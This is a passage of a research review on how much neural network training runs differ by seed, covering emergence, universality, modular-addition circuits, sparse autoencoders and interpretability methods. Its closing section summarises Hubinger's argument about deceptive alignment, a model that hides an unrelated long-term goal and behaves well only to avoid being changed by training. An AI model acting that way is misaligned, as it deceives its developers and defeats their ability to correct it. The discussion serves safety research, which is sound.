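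This affects how one reads a sudden jump in ability as models grow, which researchers call emergence. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and a share s of the runs succeed. The average score is then

0.90 s + 0.05 (1 − s)

If s rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four model sizes, the average score rises steadily from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might see a jump at any point, or none. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and hyperparameters, scores rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

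Some researchers hold that a model gains an ability when it reaches a particular size. Others, including Schaeffer and colleagues, argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for a 40-digit answer with one wrong digit, so steady progress can look sudden. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The training runs still fell into two groups, so the scoring method alone can't explain the split.

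Models below a minimum size also never succeeded. One-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never handled the longer numbers, however wide the models were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded. The smallest size at which anyone has seen an ability may therefore be larger than the smallest size that can support it.

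Pretraining large language models many times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, gave its final attention layer and output layer new random weights, and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, but others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or higher. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, every run reached this level when questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

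This is good evidence that a seed can determine whether a model learns an answer format from barely enough examples. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Because the runs shared nearly all their pretrained weights, it also doesn't show how much fresh pretraining runs would differ.

### 278 models with nearly the same loss

Yang and Park tested whether models that look alike after pretraining can differ in what they are able to learn next. The 278 six-layer transformers from their experiment with cities differed only in their starting weights and data order. As before, each model learned to calculate angles within each group of cities and was tested on angles involving cities from both groups. An answer within 10° counted as correct.

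The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score about 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, just above the best score of models that had never seen the two groups of cities together. By that standard, 216 models failed to generalise. Another 47 scored between 0.205 and 0.30, 12 scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and three scored 0.40 or more.

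Pretraining loss did not predict well which models would succeed. It accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores, and only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss scored above 0.30, about the same proportion as among all 278. To rule out differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from checkpoints where their losses matched to within about half a per cent. The scores still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Models that failed the mixed test were as accurate on angles within each group of cities as models that passed, and the median model scored 0.89 on those angles.

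Fine-tuning also introduces randomness through the order of its examples. To compare this with the effect of the pretrained model, the researchers chose 43 of the pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each one ten times with different data orders. The choice of pretrained model accounted for about 74% of the variation in scores.

They then tested whether good results came from the starting weights or from the order of the pretraining data. They combined the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data order of every other run, pretraining 90 more models. A run's original score had almost no correlation with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12), or with how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two runs it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

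Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between the starting weights and the data order, but they trained each combination only once. Slightly changing a single weight can alter the course of a whole run, so they would need to repeat the runs with tiny changes to tell whether a good combination is reliably good or whether any such change would alter its score.

The researchers next looked for what the good models had in common. After the fifth layer, each model represents a city as a set of activations. When they built the cities' true coordinates into these activations throughout training, the test score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they used another city's coordinates for each city instead, the score stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geography rather than from each city having a distinct label.

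They also transferred representations from a good model to two poor ones. During further pretraining and then fine-tuning, they added a penalty for differences between the two models' fifth-layer activations h₅ on a text x:

|h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)|²

As a comparison, they trained the poor models to copy the good model's next-token probabilities instead.

| What the poor model copied | Test score, poor model A | Test score, poor model B |
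|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| The good model's next-token probabilities | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| The good model's internal representations | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Before any copying, each poor model shared the good model's top prediction for 81% of tokens. Copying the good model's probabilities raised this share slightly but did not help with the new task. Two models can therefore make similar predictions and still differ in what they can learn from the same new examples.

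Yang and Park repeated part of the study on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which each have ten public pretraining runs. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city someone lives in and which country the city is in. For some people, the fine-tuning data had no questions about which country they lived in, so the models had to combine two facts to answer. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. These ranges are from one fine-tuning run per model, so some of the spread probably comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

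Copying representations from a stronger run raised the weakest 160-million-weight model's score from 0.222 to 0.403. Part of the gain might have come from restricting how far the representations could move, so the researchers ran a control that held the model close to its own original representations, which gave 0.256. At 410 million weights, copying from deep layers raised one weak model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Copying from earlier layers added little beyond the control, and too strong a penalty made the results worse than the control.

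The main evidence comes from an artificial task and a model with probably fewer than two million weights, judging by its dimensions. The Pythia results support the claim that representations affect later learning, but ten runs are too few to show how rare good runs are. Yang and Park also did not find a reliable way to recognise a good run in advance. They tested how well a simple probe could read the correct angle from each model before fine-tuning. The top tenth of models on this test included seven of the 15 that later scored above 0.30, and 20 that did not.

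### What most runs share

Other evidence points to a strong similarity between runs. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters, augmentation and starting weights. They saved about 150,000 checkpoints and described each one by its predictions instead of its weights. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, those predictions form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two models p and q is

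d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σ_n ln Σ_c √( p_n(c) q_n(c) )

where N is the number of images and p_n(c) is the probability that p gives to class c for image n. It is zero when all the predictions match, and grows as the two models put their probability on different classes.

Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in these distances, and 50 captured 98%, although the checkpoints could have spread out in thousands of directions. Mao and colleagues describe this as a shared low-dimensional manifold, roughly a thin curved surface along which the networks move as they train. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths on it, but the optimiser and the type of regularisation made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the others.

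The networks can still differ greatly on new inputs, because this map comes from the training images, where every network is learning to give the same labels. On test images, the median error was 9.6% for the large ResNets and 39.7% for the fully connected networks. A few dimensions can also capture the general course of training without showing which difficult images a particular run gets wrong.

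Mao and colleagues speculate that the path may curve because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late. The clearest evidence here for a shared order of learning comes from the Pythia models, which all learned how common tokens are before they learned to use context. These broad shared stages don't establish that every run learns individual examples in the same order.

The timing can vary much more between runs. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks on several tasks, using 40 random seeds for each. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, then used a statistical model to group the checkpoints into a few typical states. On two image-classification tasks, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order. On modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after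 dividing by 113, runs took different routes and some succeeded thousands of epochs before others.

How much training runs vary depends partly on the recipe, not just the task. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two standard components that stabilise training, from an image classifier, its runs began to vary too. Stabilising the networks trained on the arithmetic-like tasks made them less sensitive to the seed. A recipe can therefore narrow the range of training paths even if it doesn't specify the seed.

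Van der Wal and colleagues compared the PolyPythias runs' benchmark performance, internal representations and changes in the weights, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across runs, with some exceptions. Fehlauer and colleagues found larger differences in some of the same runs, partly because they used KL divergence, a stricter measure that is sensitive to differences in confidence. Earlier work had correlated the runs' predictions, which can correlate almost perfectly even if one model is much more confident than the other.

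### Models closer to the frontier

The models in these experiments are much smaller than current systems. The largest model Allen-Zhu trained with eight seeds has 1.3 billion weights, about 1/180 as many as Qwen3-235B, and the PolyPythias are even smaller.

Several trends suggest that larger models would behave more alike when training is rerun. Predictions reconverged faster in the larger Pythia models, the share of successful runs grew with size in the addition experiments, and variation between seeds fell with width in the networks that Vyas and colleagues studied. But Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Madaan and colleagues as evidence that runs can still vary widely at larger scales. If the pattern in the addition experiments holds, a large model will reliably learn tasks that smaller models could barely do, but whether it learns the hardest tasks within its capacity will still depend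 on the run.

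## Which internal structures repeat when training is rerun

Comparing the outputs of two runs with different seeds can't settle whether they work by the same method, because runs that share a method can still disagree on some inputs, and runs with different methods can agree on nearly all of them. Researchers who study a network's internals to explain how it works have to redo that work after every rerun if their explanation fits only one run.

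The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network's activity represents, such as a curve in an image. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits appear in every model trained in a similar way, so analysing one network reveals what the others contain. Under weak universality, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. A researcher would know what kinds of features and circuits to look for, but not which ones a given run contains.

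### What the measures of similarity can detect

The simplest way to compare two networks is to pair neurons, one from each network, that respond to the same inputs. This works even if the neurons are in a different order, but it can miss information the networks share. Suppose one network has two neurons with activities a and b, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. A rerun has two neurons with activities (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both pairs carry the same information, but no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

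Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers instead. Let X and Y hold the activities of two layers, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, shifted so that every column averages zero. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is exactly 1 for the two pairs of neurons above, because CKA ignores rotations. But features with little variance hardly affect it. If two layers share ten features with a variance of 1 and each has one private feature with a variance of 0.01, their CKA is 0.99999. A private feature that controls some rare behaviour would be practically invisible.

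Model stitching passes the output of one network's early layers through a small trained converter and into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers computed, although a flexible converter may have computed part of what they needed. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that comparisons of this kind measure the right thing, because networks are highly nonlinear and may learn similar features in different ways. They prefer to work out each network's algorithm and then compare the algorithms. This gives the most detailed answer, but so far it is practical mainly for small networks on tasks that people already understand.

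### Two ways to add on a circle

The standard test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network that adds modulo p can place each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many of the p evenly spaced places round the circle each step from t to t + 1 moves. On an ordinary clock, p is 12, k is 1 and each hour is 30°.

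Nanda and colleagues found a method of this kind in small transformers in 2023, and it later became known as the clock algorithm. The network represents a and b by their coordinates on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), then adds the two angles with identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

It gives each possible answer c the score

Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

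which is highest when c is the correct remainder. For 10 + 3, the angles 300° and 90° add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with the same fixed attention to every token, which rules out that kind of multiplication. The transformers with fixed attention still learned the task, using a method they call the pizza algorithm.

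The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07). This lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. In effect it doubles the angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a ReLU network, since |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The resulting score is approximately

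Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the network gives the second sum with lower confidence, although both answers are 1. The distance is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 4 and 10 and 3 and 9 both have their midpoint at the centre, so a network with only this circle could not compute their sums, which are 2 and 0.

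Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

Two measures distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetry compares how small changes to the representations of a and b affect the output. The effects are the same if only the midpoint of the two representations matters. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

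| Measure | Network with fixed attention (pizza) | Network with ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main directions of the number representations | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed ordinary attention into fixed attention, the trained networks shifted from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched. Because these experiments changed the recipe, they show less about reruns than about how a small change in architecture can alter the method a network learns.

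The two algorithms also leave many networks unexplained. Circular number representations appeared in only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those to future work.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

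Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of transformer learn different circuits. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Before the ReLU, the value of each neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned for a and b. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, two numbers are enough to describe the whole group, and they are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of 2. If the shifts are unrelated, the description takes four numbers, the coordinates of both original points. Mathematicians call the surface that these four numbers trace out a torus. Neither case produces the clock's sum of angles.

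Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analysed a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of its neurons, as in a pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

The two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions of neurons on this test, with a distance of 0.024 between them, where zero is a perfect match. Their distances from a plain network that adds the number representations together were 0.097 and 0.124. All three differences were statistically significant. A fourth architecture, which keeps the two representations separate, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it in the same family, because a simple projection turns the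 torus into the pizza's disc.

Part of the disagreement arises because Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the outputs and their gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mostly on the first layer of neurons. Two networks could have nearly the same first layer and still differ in how much their final scores depend on a − b. The similarity is useful for locating the parts of a network, but the difference in scores matters more for predicting which sums it will get wrong when damaged. The unifying argument also assumes that neurons follow the formula above, so networks with line-shaped number representations may need a separate account.

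The evidence for the pizza algorithm itself has a similar gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a 2024 paper on the same task, points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every possible input through the layer. Checking inputs and outputs can't show how the neurons carry out the step, so the 2024 paper tries to establish that.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set.

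Several frequencies separate the correct answer from the wrong ones better than one does. With one circle and p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 in the clock formula and the best wrong answer, its neighbour on the circle, scores 0.994. One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Adding the clock scores from those three circles gives the correct answer 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found roughly this growth in trained networks.

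This is good evidence for weak universality but little evidence for or against strong universality, because the abstract algorithm does not specify which frequencies a network uses or how its neurons combine them. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement in several ways.

In some architectures, even the set of frequencies repeats. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network of 512 neurons trained to add modulo 23. Only 11 frequencies exist for that task, and the neurons together used all of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise found that nearly equal numbers of neurons represented each available frequency. If a network uses every frequency, the seed can still affect which neuron gets which frequency, but not which frequencies appear.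 The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used only three to eight frequencies, so training selected a subset of those available.

### Fifty seeds on one group

Chughtai and colleagues studied this kind of selection in a more general task. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and so do the numbers on a clock face under addition. The network receives two operations, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

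The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe has three steps. The network converts a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining operations. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by

Q(c) = tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

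Each group has a fixed list of basic systems of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them that distinguishes between the answers. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest useful one is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to half the rearrangements and −1 to the other half. The standard representation, also on the list, uses 4×4 matrices.

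In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, 7 of the 128 neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard one, and 2 were always off. Scores calculated from these two representations alone accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the rest did not change the loss, so the algorithm seems to account for everything that affected performance.

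They then trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. Most learned two representations, usually the sign and standard ones, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied. One six-dimensional representation never appeared. The networks usually learned the sign representation first, but learned the others in a less regular order. Simpler representations tended to be more common. The standard representation also appeared more often than another four-dimensional one that would have performed better with weights of the same total size. So the recipe seems to make some representations more likely than others without determining which ones a network will learn.

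The algorithm itself appeared in all seven groups that Chughtai and colleagues tested, in both transformers and plain networks, with four seeds each. They concluded that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality. But even the weak conclusion is disputed. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits that sort operations into subsets called cosets, rather than circuits that multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues consider those circuits compatible with their own algorithm, which is more abstract and so fits more networks but reveals less about each one.

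### Noise of one millionth

Circuits can change even when two runs start from almost the same weights. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with a method that assigns each neuron a position in space, penalises long connections, and occasionally swaps neurons to shorten their connections. Most connection weights shrink to almost zero, so a drawing of the trained network shows a few separate modules.

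One such network had three modules, and removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers compare the arrangement to a vote in which each module corrects the others' mistakes.

They then added random noise to the starting weights and trained again. When the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.000001, the modules stayed in mostly the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output looked quite different. The researchers suggest that training has many points where a tiny difference can send a run into another basin. Networks trained from entirely different seeds varied more, but most still had an odd number of modules, which suits a vote, and all had similar tree-like structures.

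This fits the evidence that tiny changes early in training make ordinary runs diverge, including in their internal activity. But the researchers made the comparison by eye, and the swaps may have magnified the effect because they are more abrupt than any change in ordinary training. The researchers also didn't show that the differently connected networks used different algorithms.

### Heads and neurons in language models

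The best-known recurring circuit in language models contains induction heads, which are attention heads that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned "Captain Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Captain". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that models of many sizes with at least two layers formed these heads abruptly, at around the same early point in training. They mostly compared models of different sizes, so this is stronger evidence that the circuit is common than that its details repeat between seeds.

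In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four copies of a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, each trained from a different seed. For each token in its context, they measured how changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of that token compared with the model's overall loss, which gives 16 numbers per token. They then used a program called UMAP to make a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

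The map looked like a long snake, with word endings along its back and repeated phrases on its belly. The belly thickened as the model learned induction. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate fin, which led the researchers to discover a previously unknown structure for counting such tokens. They report that the same types of token tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four models, with some differences.

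The long shape alone is weak evidence of similarity, since a single dimension accounted for about 95% of the variance in the main model. The consistent positions of the token types are more informative because they show that the overall division of functions among the heads is similar, but four models could share that pattern and still differ in their detailed circuits.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and examined the role of individual attention heads. They compared the distance between a model's two representations of a word with people's ratings of how related the meanings are. In the main version of the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, performance improved sharply around training steps 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000. Two heads in one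 layer began to attend to the clarifying word at about the same time, and disabling them made the model worse at the task.

Rivière and Trott report reproducing this developmental analysis across all the random seeds of the 14-million-weight model, which has nine additional runs. A head's number within a layer is arbitrary, so only its role can recur across runs. Even that role was narrow in the main version of this model, where the heads were sensitive to the position of the clarifying word and to whether it was an adjective or a verb. Heads in a 410-million-weight model were less sensitive to these changes.

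Single neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the next-token prediction more or less certain.

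The result means that an explanation written in terms of individual neurons will mostly not carry over to the next run. The models may still have shared more than 5% of what they learned, because reruns can spread the same information over their neurons in different ways, as in the example with a and b.

### Different explanations of the same network

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of features. It can use only a few features for each input, which makes each one more likely to have a single recognisable meaning.

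Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. More features were shared with an older type of autoencoder.

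This instability comes from the autoencoders. The language model's weights were identical every time, so the result is not evidence that language models differ between runs. But it does affect how researchers should compare models. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two different models would not show that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

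A single network can also contain several circuits that each explain the same behaviour. Suppose two hidden units both output 1 when x and y are both true and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" if their total is above 0.5. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so do both together. A method that searches for a circuit sufficient for the behaviour could return any of these three.

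Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how common such ambiguity can be. They studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of the computation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm was ambiguous too, since several algorithms could match the same network equally well.

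This ambiguity arises because more than one explanation can meet the criteria for a good one. Stricter criteria could rule some candidates out. In the two-unit example, requiring the explanation to include every unit that contributes to the total would leave only the circuit with both. For large models, nobody can list all the candidates, so finding one circuit that passes a test doesn't show that it is the only one. Two research teams could therefore publish different circuits for the same behaviour even if they studied the same weights.

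### Whether representations converge as models grow

Most of this evidence comes from small networks, and larger ones might be more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They suggest that the models are all approaching the same statistical description of the world that produced the data. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few.

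Huh and colleagues' main measure finds an example's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counts how many the two models share. Agreement between image and language models rose with the language models' ability, but reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this reflects strong but noisy alignment or weak alignment.

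One criticism is that the results depend on the test data. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, found that two vision models may look similar on one data set but not on another. How well the comparisons carried over depended on the models' training objective.

Size itself can also inflate the scores. If two layers contain nothing but unrelated random numbers, their linear CKA on n examples is about

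d / (n + d)

where d is the number of neurons in each layer. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,000. A researcher who compared ever wider networks on the same examples would see them "converge" even if they had nothing in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the examples to find out what score chance alone would give. When they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Models still matched significantly in which examples they placed near each other, but not in the distances between them. This supports a narrower version of the original hypothesis, in which large models come to group similar things together without sharing a full internal geometry.

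Longer training doesn't necessarily remove internal differences either. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of text. An ordinary model started from random weights, while others were first trained on logical derivations or on strings of brackets. The logic and bracket models both finished with a perplexity of 11.07, and the ordinary model with 11.18. But according to CKA, the logic model's middle layers were less similar to the ordinary model's than the bracket model's were. The logic model also scored 87.4% on a set of language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the bracket model and 77.3% for the ordinary one.

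This doesn't rule out convergence in much larger models, and the different starts make it a harder case than a plain rerun.

Networks with similar representations can still use different algorithms. The clock and pizza networks both arranged numbers on circles, but the scores they computed from those circles depended on a − b to very different degrees. Researchers therefore still have to examine a particular model to find out how it uses its representations.

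## What this means for explaining a trained model

Anyone who wants to explain a trained model can examine its finished weights to learn what it does now, study its development during training to learn how it came to do that, or reason from the recipe to work out what another run would probably produce. Advocates of different approaches are therefore often answering different questions.

### Examining the finished weights

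Once training ends, it can affect the model's outputs only through the weights it produced. This is the basic argument for mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as explaining a model's behaviour by uncovering the causal mechanisms behind it.

Fixed weights also allow unusually well-controlled experiments. A researcher can switch off one attention head, run the same input again under the same numerical conditions, and attribute any change in the output to that head. The weights don't change between the two tests, and anyone with a copy of them can repeat the experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. In their view, how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question,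 and a proper explanation must be causal and falsifiable.

A repeatable result for one input may not hold for others. In the small network from the forward-pass example, the second hidden unit is off for the input (1, 2), so disabling it changes nothing. For the input (2, 1), disabling the same unit lowers the score for "red" from 5.5 to 2.5. Both results are exact, but a researcher who tried only (1, 2) would wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing.

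The search for a circuit can be unstable too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding by Méloux and colleagues that one popular search method can return substantially different circuits when rerun on the same data. The paper proposes a more stable method and tests it with 40 random seeds on image classifiers. On average, two circuits found for the same class shared 97% of the components that appeared in either. But the test repeated only the search, so it doesn't show that a retrained network would contain the same circuit.

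### Studying how the model developed

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) criticises methods that look only at the finished model. Saphra compares trained networks to organisms, whose features often make sense only as products of evolution. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it helped early in training and later lost its function. It may also be a side effect of training that never had a function. A researcher who finds such a structure can easily invent a purpose for it. Intervening on the structure doesn't always expose the mistake, she argues, because doing so can push the network into unfamiliar states where it behaves erratically.

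Training history can also rule out a rival explanation. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs were getting trapped in separate basins. But one cluster might have contained slower models that would have joined the other with more training. The finished models alone could not settle the question, so the researchers looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it over time, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

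Developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form during training, can also help researchers interpret what they find in a trained model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could identify a direction in a model's activations as a trace of training order because they knew that order. Someone with only the final weights might have found the same direction, but would have struggled to tell what it represented.

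Saphra concedes that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property, can be made without studying the model's training history. If disabling a leftover from earlier in training changes the output, that leftover is still part of how the model works.

Some of the disagreement is about what "why" means. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything works. That is right if the question is why training produced a certain mechanism. But the weights contain everything needed to explain how the mechanism turns an input into an answer, even when the training history makes that explanation easier to find.

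### Reasoning from the recipe

The attraction of reasoning from the recipe is that it could warn developers about a model before they train it, including about behaviour that no test would reveal. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) is an ambitious example. Hubinger imagines a model that does almost perfectly what its developers reward, and considers three mechanisms that could be responsible:

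- The model has the developers' goal built in.
- It has the goal of finding out what they want and doing that.
- It has an unrelated long-term goal, and behaves well only so that training won't change that goal.

The last of these is deceptive alignment. All three lead to the same behaviour in training, so Hubinger asks which of them training is most likely to produce. He gives separate answers for high and low path dependence.

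When path dependence is high, Hubinger starts from a half-trained model with rough goals, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always on the right. Training would have to perfect the exact goal before the model learned that it was in training. He thinks this is unlikely, because each refinement of the goal brings a smaller gain than the last. Teaching the model to refer reliably to its developers' wishes also takes many small corrections. Turning the rough goals into long-term ones takes much less change, and the model then serves those goals by doing whatever scores well.

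If path dependence is low, the result depends on what kinds of algorithm training favours overall. Hubinger considers whether training favours simple algorithms or fast ones. Favouring simplicity makes deception more likely, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, while only one goal exactly matches the developers' goal. Favouring speed makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal. He expects simplicity to have the stronger effect, since networks only just large enough to fit their data tend to generalise badly.

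He therefore forecasts deception in both cases, but the remedies differ. With high path dependence, developers could inspect a half-trained model and correct its goals before deception appeared. Hebbar and Hubinger add that the results of such an early check would be more likely to hold for the finished model. With low path dependence, later training could wipe out whatever the check had found, but small differences between laboratories' procedures would matter less.

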